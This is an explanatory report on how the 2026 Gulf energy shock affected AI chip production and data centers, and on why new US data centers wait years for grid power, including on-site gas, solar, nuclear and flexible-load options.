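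Companies have reasons to reassure investors, so their sales are better evidence than their statements. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports that TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier. TSMC's gross margin fell, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to larger shipments from a new manufacturing process rather than to energy. Higher prices can also raise revenue, but growth this large would be hard to achieve if TSMC's factories kept losing power.

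We can be less sure about South Korea. Pan notes that it bought around 20% of its LNG from the Middle East in 2025, and that its stock market fell almost 20% when the war broke out. Since most AI chips are useless without memory, a long interruption to memory production at Samsung or SK Hynix should eventually have reduced orders for TSMC's chips. TSMC's forecast of even higher sales in the fourth quarter suggests that its customers did not expect such an interruption.

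### Helium and other materials

Chip factories also lost one of their main sources of helium, which they use to cool wafers and prevent unwanted chemical reactions. The Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar, which extracts it while processing natural gas. Pan reports that helium prices jumped after Iranian drones struck Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex in March, and that Taiwan and South Korea get most of their imported helium from the Gulf.

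Epoch AI cites an estimate that the semiconductor industry uses 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappeared, the rest would still be almost three times what the industry needs. Chipmakers would have to outbid other users, such as hospitals with MRI scanners, and get the helium delivered in time. Experts interviewed by The New York Times thought chipmakers could outbid the others, though some expected trouble with transport. The United States produces about a third of the world's helium, and SK Hynix and Samsung were trying to buy more there.

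South Korea said in the spring that its helium reserves would last through June. TSMC told investors that it had helium in stock and suppliers in several regions, and it later reported record profits for July to September. A company that could not replace its Gulf helium would probably have been in trouble by then. These reports do not show how much chipmakers paid for helium, but helium, like electricity, is a small part of the cost of an AI chip.

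Pan also worries about supplies of bromine and sulfur. Chipmakers need bromine, and South Korea gets over 90% of its bromine from Israel. About half of the world's seaborne sulfur, which copper producers need, used to pass through the strait. A copper shortage could raise the cost of the cables and transformers that connect data centers to the grid, so the Gulf crisis could make power harder to get even in places with plenty of gas.

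### Data centers in Europe and Asia

Epoch AI thought data centers in Europe and Asia were at greater risk than chip factories, because data center owners make less profit and electricity is a larger part of their costs. It did not expect working data centers to shut down, but thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built. Smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily would be the most vulnerable.

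If electricity prices had risen in step with gas prices, gas in both regions would have been expensive enough by October to cause an increase of about 10%. That would reach the bottom of Epoch AI's range only in the worst case. Epoch also cites an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that closing the strait for a year could push European gas to $40 per MMBtu, about 3.5 times the February price. By the same reasoning, that would add at most 17% to the cost of an H100.

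Developers would also have to believe that high prices will last, and the evidence for that is mixed. The IEA's *Low storage buffers in Europe could prolong global gas market tightness* (2026) finds that markets could stay tight well into 2027. gCaptain's *Europe Draws More LNG as Hormuz Crisis Tightens Global Market* (2026) reports that European stores were about 70% full in late September, compared with a five-year seasonal average of 86%, so Europe will probably need to buy unusually large amounts of gas next summer. On the other hand, companies are building a lot of new LNG capacity. The IEA expects the war to reduce global LNG supply by a total of 140 billion cubic meters between 2026 and 2030, only 15% of the new supply due over that period. A developer who starts building a data center now and opens it in 2028 might therefore never pay 2026 prices.

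Some of the lost projects could move to the United States, but this would help less if American sites are already short of grid connections. A project that leaves Frankfurt because of the price of gas might then be delayed by a local shortage in Virginia, where it would have to wait for a substation. Epoch AI therefore expected a long closure to have some effect on the total amount of AI computing, even though most of it is in America.

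### Attacks on the Gulf and the loss of its money

The war also threatened data centers directly. In early March, drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, and Epoch AI reports that the damage interrupted some of Amazon's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. They also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned capacity of over 1 GW at first and 5 GW eventually.

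This risk has little to do with electricity prices. A developer can pay for expensive power but may not be able to insure a building that Iran has threatened to bomb. Pan expects investors to remember the attacks even if the war ends soon, and to choose places that are easier to protect. The loss to AI as a whole would be limited. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies produce only around 2% of world GDP and electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

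The Gulf may matter more as a source of money. Its sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, and its governments and companies have reportedly committed $300 billion to AI. Much of this wealth comes from oil and gas. Before the war, ships carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still exporting more than 5 million a day through pipelines that avoid it. Higher prices made up for some of the loss. In August the EIA expected oil to average $87 a barrel in 2026, compared with $69 in 2025. But that 26% increase cannot compensate an exporter that has no such pipeline and has lost most of its sales.

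Saudi Arabia and the UAE both said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. Even if they had stopped investing in AI, most of the industry's funding would have remained. Epoch AI estimates that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while worldwide spending on AI equipment and buildings may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Losing $50 billion would cut a $1 trillion total by 5%. The big technology companies pay for most of their data centers from their own profits or by selling bonds. A withdrawal would have had a greater effect on AI developers that depend on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

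Expensive energy could also slow computing indirectly, because it raises inflation and central banks often respond by raising interest rates. Cheap American gas offers no protection against this. If a company borrows $40,000 to buy a chip and repays the loan over five years, a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 7% adds about $260 a year to its payments. An increase of a little under three percentage points would therefore cost as much as a 70% rise in the price of an H100's electricity. The true effect would be larger, since companies also borrow for buildings, servers and power equipment. A recession could do more harm than higher interest rates or electricity prices, by reducing what customers are willing to spend on AI.

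### How Epoch AI's forecast has held up

In April, Epoch AI predicted that the war would not be "a huge deal" for the AI sector, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It made exceptions for a much wider war and severe damage to the world economy. The forecast had many caveats, including that its author was not an expert on oil and gas.

The closure lasted, and gas became much more expensive than it was when Epoch AI wrote. The prediction still looks right for chip production and American data centers, which Epoch rated as the two most important parts of the supply chain. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from more than 30% in April to slightly more than 40% in July. Its customers were ordering chips for data centers that would run for years, so they evidently did not expect energy prices to make those chips unprofitable.

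The forecast is harder to judge for Europe, Asia and the Gulf. We can't tell from strong chip sales where the chips will go or how soon they will have power. We also don't know how many chips companies would have ordered without the war. AI spending was growing so quickly that a slowdown of a few percent would be almost invisible in TSMC's results.

### Europe in 2022

Europe had already been through a larger price shock. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia cut off most of the gas it sent to Europe by pipeline. That August, the European gas price peaked at about €340 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its October 2026 high. Fertilizer plants and aluminum smelters cut production or closed, but Epoch AI's author knew of no general shutdown among Europe's most profitable factories.

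Data centers kept growing too. In Ireland, where gas generates about half of the electricity, the Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 31% more electricity in 2022 than in 2021. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because most were not AI data centers and many operators had bought power in advance at lower prices. Governments also spent heavily to hold down energy bills.

Judging by the H100 figures, AI data centers could have kept running even without such protection. At €340 per megawatt-hour, the gas needed to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity cost about €0.68, or roughly $0.68 at the time. At that price, an H100 would use over $8,000 of electricity a year, which is more than half its rent but well below the $13,000 at which the owner in the earlier example would switch it off. Nobody would have planned a new data center around such a price, but it lasted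 only days, and by the spring of 2023 European gas cost less than €50. The 2026 shock has had a much lower peak, but in December, nine months after the war began, European gas was still more than twice as expensive as before the war.

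## What keeps new data centers waiting for electricity?

Many developers of new data centers cannot get electricity from the grid this year or next at any price. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait can be as long as seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the delay comes from how utilities process requests and from slow equipment deliveries. Some regions also have too few power plants to meet peak demand.

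### From request to first power

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a specific amount of power at a site, often with a deposit and proof that it controls the land. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then add the data center to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a new 500 MW user can overload a line or transformer many miles away. If the simulation shows an overload, the engineers work out which equipment needs upgrading and what that would cost.

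After seeing the estimate, the developer decides whether to continue. If it does, the engineers design the physical connection and give a second estimate. The developer then signs a connection agreement, and the utility orders equipment, obtains permits and builds the upgrades. Finally, the utility tests the equipment and energizes the site (switches on its supply).

A data center may open long before the grid can supply all the power it needs. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a Works in Progress magazine article, reports that the grid could provide only 8 MW when xAI's Memphis data center started up in 2024. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for grid upgrades.

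New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue, and their waits are much better documented. The table shows the median time from a plant's request to its commercial operation. The earlier figures come from Works in Progress and Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), an annual survey of the queues. The lab's newer figure, for 2025, comes from Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). The last row comes from *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with the lab.

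| Year the plant began operating | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months |
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2023 | 55 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | about 60 months |
| 2026, first half | about 58 months |

Interconnection.fyi's previous figure was 5.5 years (66 months), so waits may have begun to fall, but half a year of completed plants is a small sample.

Most of the wait comes before construction. The median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, while the plants that opened that year had waited 55 months in all. These are different plants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that studies and negotiations take up about three-fifths of the wait. The first stage still took well over three years in 2025, according to a July 2026 summary of Berkeley Lab's work by the American Public Power Association.

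These medians do not measure how long a typical data center waits, and the seven years in Northern Virginia is the upper end for one crowded area. But the two queues are linked, because a region with no spare capacity needs a new power plant before it can promise electricity to a new data center. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that companies typically want their power within two years. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center will also take about two years to build. If a data center and its power plant were both started today, the data center could be ready three years before the plant.

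### First come, first served

Grid operators have traditionally studied requests to connect in the order they arrived. Regulators chose this rule in the early 2000s because they worried that utilities would favor their own power plants, and the grid had plenty of room at the time. Applying cost almost nothing, so developers could file requests for several sites and build at the cheapest one. Longer waits gave them more reason to file extra requests, which lengthened the waits further.

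Of the generating capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after signing a connection agreement, they withdraw more than 40% of the time.

Withdrawals also delay the projects that remain. Suppose one plant needs a new power line, and engineers study the next plant assuming the line will exist. If the first developer drops out, the engineers may have to redo the second study, and the second developer may have to pay for the line. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

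Under this first-come rule, companies cannot pay for an earlier place in the queue, which weakens the argument that those able to pay for chips can also pay for power. Works in Progress proposes that grid operators auction places in a fast track instead. If they did this for data centers as well as power plants, companies could pay to shorten their wait. AI companies could probably outbid most other applicants, who would then wait longer.

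Texas has also reduced delays by letting a new power plant connect before the utility finishes the upgrades, as long as the plant shuts down when the lines are full. Other US grids offer similar terms, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they request, because otherwise they would lose the payments for being available at peak times.

In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered grid operators to study projects in groups, ask for larger deposits and penalize withdrawals. Generation and storage capacity in US queues fell from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025. In California it halved, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

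The queue can shrink without more electricity becoming available. Developers withdrew over 750 GW of requests in 2025, and many of those projects would never have produced power. Four regional grid operators, including those in California and Texas, signed agreements for record amounts of capacity that year, which is a better sign that supply will grow.

Data center requests to connect to the grid are still growing. In Texas they rose from 143.5 GW in October 2025 to the 474 GW reported in September 2026, about five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. The Texas utility commission had planned to discourage weak applications with a non-refundable fee, but in September it dropped the fee and gave developers longer deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). That will probably leave more speculative requests in the queue.

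Federal rules for large users are also unsettled. In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for data centers (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It had proposed reducing the supply to large users that did not add enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If that works, it would remove much of the delay before construction, but developers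 would still have to wait for equipment.

### Transformers and gas turbines

Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that American manufacturers needed about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers. Gas turbines were at least as hard to get. CSIS reports that GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens had orders stretching past 2028. It concludes that a developer who ordered a turbine in 2025 would probably not have a working plant until 2030 or later, although building a gas plant can take as little as a year.

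Demand for turbines seems to have grown since then. Interconnection.fyi counts 305 GW of gas plants in US queues in mid-2026, 66% more than at the end of 2024. For comparison, American companies built a little over 220 GW during the gas boom of 2001 to 2005. Developers will withdraw many of the queued plants, but even half of that capacity would mean many new orders for the three main manufacturers, which are already booked for years.

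We should treat the lead times with some caution because many come from the companies that sell the equipment, which benefit if customers believe they must order early and pay more. Their order books may also include turbines for projects that will never go ahead, as the grid queue does. Anthropic had an interest too, because it was asking the government for faster permits and support for equipment makers. But manufacturers have a good reason to add factories slowly, because the last boom in gas power ended with far more power plants than anyone needed.

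Late delivery of this equipment probably harms AI companies more than high prices do. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which will train models for OpenAI, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW at its peak. If a gas plant of that size costs $3 billion, doubling its price would add at most 7.5% to the cost of the campus. A year's delay, by contrast, would lose about $15,000 in rent for each idle H100, enough to pay for 15 years of the chip's electricity at US prices.

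### Spare energy and short peaks

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its few busiest hours, so many of them are little used for the rest of the year. Works in Progress calculates that 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half of 2024.

Imagine a grid that can count on 120 GW from its power plants. Its demand averages 60 GW and peaks at 100 GW on a hot afternoon. Over the year it uses only half the energy its plants could produce. Its reserve margin, measured as a share of the peak, is only 20%:

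*reserve margin = (120 − 100) / 100 = 20%*

If data centers that run day and night add 10 GW of demand, the grid still uses only 58% of the energy it could produce, but the peak rises to 110 GW and the margin drops to 9%. Planners need a margin because some plants break down and some summers are hotter than expected. If they want at least 15%, this grid can accept only about 4 GW of new data centers before it needs another plant.

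Planners also have to estimate how much each plant will contribute when demand peaks, which may be much less than its rated output. Under the PJM ratings that CSIS uses, a nuclear plant counts for 95% of its rated capacity, coal for 84%, gas for 78%, onshore wind for 34% and solar for 13%. To cover a new 1 GW data center, PJM would need about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels. If the panels averaged 20% of their rated output, they would produce about 50% more energy over the year than the data center used, but PJM would still need that many because so little of their output comes when the grid is short of power.

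This explains how the United States could add 172 GW of rated capacity between 2010 and about 2024, for a total of 1,318 GW, without becoming better prepared for peaks. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stayed flat or fallen because wind and solar had replaced coal. The adjustment is rough because solar contributes more to meeting peaks in some regions than in others, and adding batteries makes it more useful after sunset.

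### The summer of 2026

The Texas and PJM grids, which have the most data center construction, both set demand records in 2026, but PJM came much closer to running short of power.

Texas broke its record for electricity demand on July 21 and again on July 22. By mid-August the record was 91.1 GW, and the grid operator, ERCOT, expected to exceed it within days, according to *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026). ERCOT had met the previous record with more than 20 GW to spare. Prices also stayed low, and IEEFA credits new solar plants and batteries in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*. IEEFA is a research group that campaigns for a move away from fossil fuels, but the large reserve is consistent with its explanation.

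ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects demand to double by 2032 (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80% of the new large users seeking a connection will have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). But most of those users may not exist by then, and if developers built only a fifth of what they have requested, there might be no shortfall.

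PJM had a harder year. Its demand reached about 168,000 MW on July 2, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, an account by PJM's head of system operations (Souder, 2026). The previous record, from 2006, was 165,563 MW. PJM also used demand response, which pays customers in advance for agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is strained. It called on those customers on nine days in 2026 up to mid-October, compared with eight days from 2015 to 2024.

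The Department of Energy also gave PJM emergency powers over data centers. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), which announced the order of July 14, says that PJM could direct backup generators to run "as a last resort", which meant during the most serious level of grid emergency or just before declaring one. Some news coverage, such as Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, overstated the orders by suggesting that the government had ordered data centers off the grid. The department had issued nine such orders by mid-October, and PJM had never used the power they gave it.

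Besides the heat, PJM had difficulty in September in the hours just after sunset, when solar output falls faster than demand. Some plants also had electricity that the lines could not carry to Virginia, Maryland and Washington, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026). This limited the supply to the region with the world's largest cluster of data centers.

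PJM issued emergency procedures in mid-October, when the weather was warm but not extreme, because 61,000 MW of generation was out of service, mostly for planned maintenance or construction. Plant owners normally do this work in spring and autumn, when people use less heating and air conditioning. Data centers use almost as much electricity in October as in July, so as more of them are built, it becomes harder to find a safe time to shut down a plant for maintenance.

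Data centers are only one cause of PJM's problems, and supply has probably mattered as much as demand. Data centers draw about 11,000 MW, or 6.5% of the July peak, which was only 1.5% above the record set twenty years earlier. Souder says that the 61,000 MW of outages left PJM with 66% of its fleet, which implies a total of around 180,000 MW. That is only about 7% above the July peak, before allowing for any breakdowns.

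PJM nevertheless got through the summer without cutting off its data centers. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect new customers they cannot reliably serve. If he is right, a shortage will mostly affect data centers that have not opened yet, which will wait longer or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

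### How many projects has a lack of power stopped?

Ben Hertz-Shargel, an analyst at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, attributes a slowdown in new US data center plans largely to utilities that cannot expand their grids and power plants quickly enough. The firm's figures, reported in *A bend in the trajectory* (Munis, 2026), show that developers added 25 GW of plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. At the end of the year, they had plans for data centers that would need 241 GW in total, but were actively working on only a third of them.

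Hertz-Shargel expects that many of the other two-thirds, about 160 GW, will never go ahead, but a lack of power is only one possible reason. New plans may have dropped simply because developers had enough projects to work on after the total more than doubled during the year. Wood Mackenzie also found that Google and Meta were choosing grid connections over their own power plants, which suggests they thought the grid could supply them.

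Burke, an insurance executive, predicts that 50 to 60% of data center projects will take longer than the one or two years that companies hope for. This is one person's guess, and it does not separate lack of power from other causes of delay. Many projects would miss that target anyway, because a very large data center can take two years to build even with power available.

Statements from AI companies are more direct evidence of a power shortage. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters of chips if it could get the energy. Executives who say this are often also asking for faster permits, so they may have a reason to overstate the problem. xAI's behavior in Memphis is harder to dismiss, because the company paid for generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant on the grid. This is good evidence that the grid was short of power at that site, but much weaker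 evidence that the shortage reduced xAI's compute, because the company did get its data center running.

To count the capacity lost to a lack of power, we would need to know, for each late project, whether the chips, money, permits and customers were ready before the electricity was. The Wood Mackenzie totals and Burke's estimate don't include that information, so they could overstate the loss. They could also understate it, because a developer who hears about a seven-year wait and never applies does not appear in any list of delayed projects.

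## How can developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers who can't get a grid connection in time can generate their own electricity, offer to use less power at peak times in return for an earlier connection, or build somewhere else. They can afford to pay more than the usual price for electricity. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimate in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that an AI cloud company earns $10–12 million a year from each megawatt. An extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost it $876,000 a year per megawatt, which is less than a tenth of that revenue.

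### Gas plants at the data center

Most on-site generation (a data center's own power plant, also called behind-the-meter generation) runs on natural gas. In a gas turbine, burning gas heats compressed air, which expands and spins a generator. A large combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, converting over 60% of the gas's energy into electricity. Smaller turbines, some adapted from jet engines, usually waste the exhaust heat, but crews can bring them in by truck and install them in weeks. Gas engines work like car engines but can be over 45 feet long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas chemically, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but almost no other pollution, so permits are easier to get.

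The sizes, prices and times in the table come mostly from Pandey and colleagues. The price of the large plant is based on an assumed $3 billion for 1.2 GW.

| | Size of one unit | Price per kW | Wait for delivery | Time to install | Rough cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | over 250 MW | $2,500 | several years | 24–30 months | 7 cents |
| Small turbines | 5–60 MW | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months | weeks | 6–7.5 cents |
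| Engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months | 6–7 cents |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | weeks | 8–10.5 cents |

The last column is a simple estimate. It assumes that gas costs $3.37 per MMBtu, that the owner repays the equipment over 15 years at 10% interest, and that the plant has 35% more capacity than the data center uses. It leaves out maintenance, pipeline charges and pollution controls.

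The spare capacity is necessary because a single plant has no other plants to make up for lost power when a turbine stops. The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time. To come close to that reliability, a 200 MW data center might need nine 30 MW turbines, with seven running, one ready to start and one free for maintenance. Larger turbines need proportionally more backup because each breakdown removes more of the supply.

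Pandey and colleagues find that on-site gas usually costs more than grid power, sometimes much more, partly because of maintenance and the repayment period. If the developer expects a grid connection in five years and wants to recover the cost of small turbines by then, the midpoint of the estimate rises from 6.7 to 10.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The earlier figures for the H100 imply that American data centers pay about 8 cents.

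Many developers plan to use their generators as "bridge power" until the grid connection arrives and as backup afterward. At Abilene, OpenAI's partners have installed ten turbines with 360 MW of capacity. People involved told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight buildings there until new transmission lines opened. Bridge power suits training because large clusters of chips often fail anyway. Developers already expect interruptions, so they need fewer spare generators.

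Developers who want to generate power from gas on site are limited mainly by the supply of equipment. Four Western companies make most of the blades and vanes for gas turbines, and they also supply jet engine makers. GE Vernova plans to produce 24 GW of turbines a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 output. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW a year to over 30 GW by 2028–2030. This output has to serve customers worldwide. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells, is expanding faster but aims for only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Air permits can also add a year or more to a project, even in Texas.

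### xAI in Memphis

xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought in 2026, was the first to show how fast this could go. In 2024 it turned a vacant factory in South Memphis into Colossus 1, a data center for training its Grok models. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days. It avoided the factories' waiting lists by renting 16 MW turbines from one company and 34 truck-mounted engines from another. It also installed large batteries, which smooth out the sudden swings in power that training causes.

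xAI did much the same for Colossus 2, but parked the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that state regulators counted 46 turbines there in May 2026 and 69 in July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW. That is more than most nuclear reactors produce.

Part of xAI's speed came from running turbines without air permits, which other developers could not count on being allowed to do. *How come I can't breathe?* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that flights over the Memphis site in 2025 revealed 35 turbines, none of which had the pollution controls that federal rules usually require. The county later issued a permit for 15. According to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, Mississippi allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without a permit, but the US Environmental Protection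 Agency restated in January 2026 that such machines need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. In July, Mississippi let 13 turbines stay past the one-year limit and set a timetable for retiring the rest as xAI opens 41 permanent ones.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and contributes to smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to compare the air in South Memphis before and after June 2024 for TIME. The average concentration of nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3%, but peak levels immediately around the data center rose by 79%. Wind blowing the exhaust over different places at different times could explain this pattern. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out changes in weather, traffic or other industry, and satellites measure the gas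 through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just where people breathe it.

Portable turbines also burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant would for the same electricity. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the plant, estimates that 59 of the Southaven turbines would release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if they ran all the time, according to WPLN, a Tennessee radio station.

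### Solar panels and batteries

Developers can usually build a solar farm in a year or two, and it needs no turbines. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* quotes former energy officials from the Biden and first Trump administrations who favor solar with batteries as the fastest way to add supply. One of them, Neil Chatterjee, said some gas would also be necessary.

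A data center runs all night, so relying on solar power requires extra panels and batteries. If solar panels average 20% of their rated output, a steady 1 kW requires 5 kW of panels. If they produce most of their electricity in eight hours, the other 16 hours require 16 kilowatt-hours of batteries. Electricity from large solar farms cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour worldwide in 2024, according to a blog post by mariohsouto (2026). If batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour installed, and the owner finances them on the same terms as the gas plants, they add 4.8 cents. The total is about 9 cents, and probably more in the United States, where solar farms cost more than the world average.

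That system would supply enough power on a normal sunny day but not through a cloudy week. Adding enough batteries to last several days would be very expensive, so most developers would want gas generators or a grid connection as backup. These developers would burn much less gas than xAI does but would still have to wait for much of the same equipment.

Land also limits solar power. At about 6 acres per megawatt, the 5 GW of panels for a 1 GW data center would cover 47 square miles, twice the area of Manhattan. Ten such data centers would need 50 GW of panels, about as much as the United States installed in 2024.

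### Restarted and new nuclear reactors

A closed reactor already has its buildings and a grid connection, so the owner can repair it and ask regulators for permission to restart. Constellation Energy said in 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the power to Microsoft. Repaying that sum over 20 years at 10% interest would cost just under 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus fuel and staff. The number of suitable reactors limits this approach. Restarting Three Mile Island, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa would provide about 2.2 GW in total.

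New reactors could supply far more power, but not soon. The latest two in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than a decade to build and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW. Financed at 10% interest over 40 years, construction alone costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Several companies hope to make smaller reactors in factories for less, but at the end of 2025 Pandey and colleagues did not expect nuclear power to add much new supply within about three years. An AI company can also buy electricity from a working reactor, but then other customers have to get theirs elsewhere.

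### Cutting back at peak times

A flexible load is a user that agrees to draw less power from the grid during the few hours when demand is highest. A data center can do this by pausing some of its computing, moving it to another site, or switching to batteries and generators. Since grids have plenty of spare capacity in most hours, a utility could connect such a user without first building another power plant.

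The best-known estimate of how much this could help comes from Duke University. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas that cover 95% of US peak demand. For each area, they took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted how much of it would exceed the limit:

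*share cut = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) / (8,760 × L)*

Here D is the existing demand in that hour, L is the new load and P is the seasonal limit. If existing demand is 95 GW, the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW, the new users must cut 5 GW, half their draw. In most hours they cut nothing. The researchers increased L until the average share cut over the nine years reached 0.25%, then added up the results for the 22 areas.

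The grid could serve an estimated 76 GW of new demand, a tenth of US peak demand, if the new users accepted cuts of 0.25% in their annual electricity use. That rises to 98 GW with cuts of 0.5%, and to 126 GW with cuts of 1%. At 0.25%, the average area would need cuts in 85 hours a year, lasting an average of 1.7 hours at a time. In 88% of those hours, the new users could keep at least half of their power.

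Norris and colleagues warn that their Duke study did not check whether power lines could deliver the electricity. *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, nonetheless described the study as showing that about 100 GW could connect with no upgrades to power supply or delivery. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the article, runs Emerald AI, which sells software for making data centers flexible. However, the study's method may underestimate generating capacity, because grids have reserves above the highest demand they have ever met.

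*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tested the idea with a more detailed model, which kept all US power plants at 2024 levels and placed new users where they would cause the fewest problems. It found room for 50 GW of new demand with cuts of less than 0.1% of the new users' annual electricity. But in 14 of 16 regions, those users had to give up more than 90% of their power in at least one hour. A data center would therefore need to be able to shut down almost completely or have enough backup power for the whole site.

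Developers also aren't building in the best places for this. If 49 GW of new data centers went where companies have announced them, about 13 GW would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The model puts less than 4 GW there. The South Atlantic data centers would lose about 2% of their electricity, over more than 550 hours a year.

Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds, mainly because the model leaves out bottlenecks within regions. But it also assumes that no region had spare reserve capacity in 2024, so it could underestimate the room in regions that did. They consider the industry's claim of 100 GW about twice what is practical. Yet in their model, the grid can fit 100 GW with cuts of 0.5%, almost the same as the Duke result. The disagreement is mostly about whether data centers would accept cuts, some nearly total, in about 146 hours a year, and whether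 developers would build where the grid has room.

### Why operators resist, and what trials have shown

A data center that earns $11 million a year per megawatt loses about $1,250 of revenue per megawatt for each hour without power, while the electricity for that hour costs about $80 per megawatt. Norris and colleagues note that most utility programs have paid too little to make up for lost business. Many data centers have also promised their customers almost uninterrupted service, and chatbot users expect prompt answers. Training can be delayed, but thousands of chips work on the same calculation, so losing some of them can stop the rest. The operator may also lose any work done since the last saved copy of the model.

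These costs are small compared with the cost of waiting. Cutting a year's computing by 0.25% loses about 22 hours of revenue, equivalent to adding 0.3 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. Connecting one year earlier gains as much revenue as 400 years of such cuts would lose. A developer should therefore be willing to accept the cuts if the utility promises an earlier connection date in return, but such offers are still uncommon. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that electricity markets can pay power plants to produce less when supply is too high, but have no comparable way to pay large users to cut back when power is scarce.

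Trials of temporarily cutting data centers' power use have been encouraging but modest. In Phoenix, a working AI data center cut its use by 25% for three hours, but Johnson and colleagues found that most regions would sometimes need cuts of 90%. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several US states, Europe and Taiwan. A bitcoin miner in Texas has cut its use by as much as 95%, but it loses much less revenue per megawatt cut than an AI company would.

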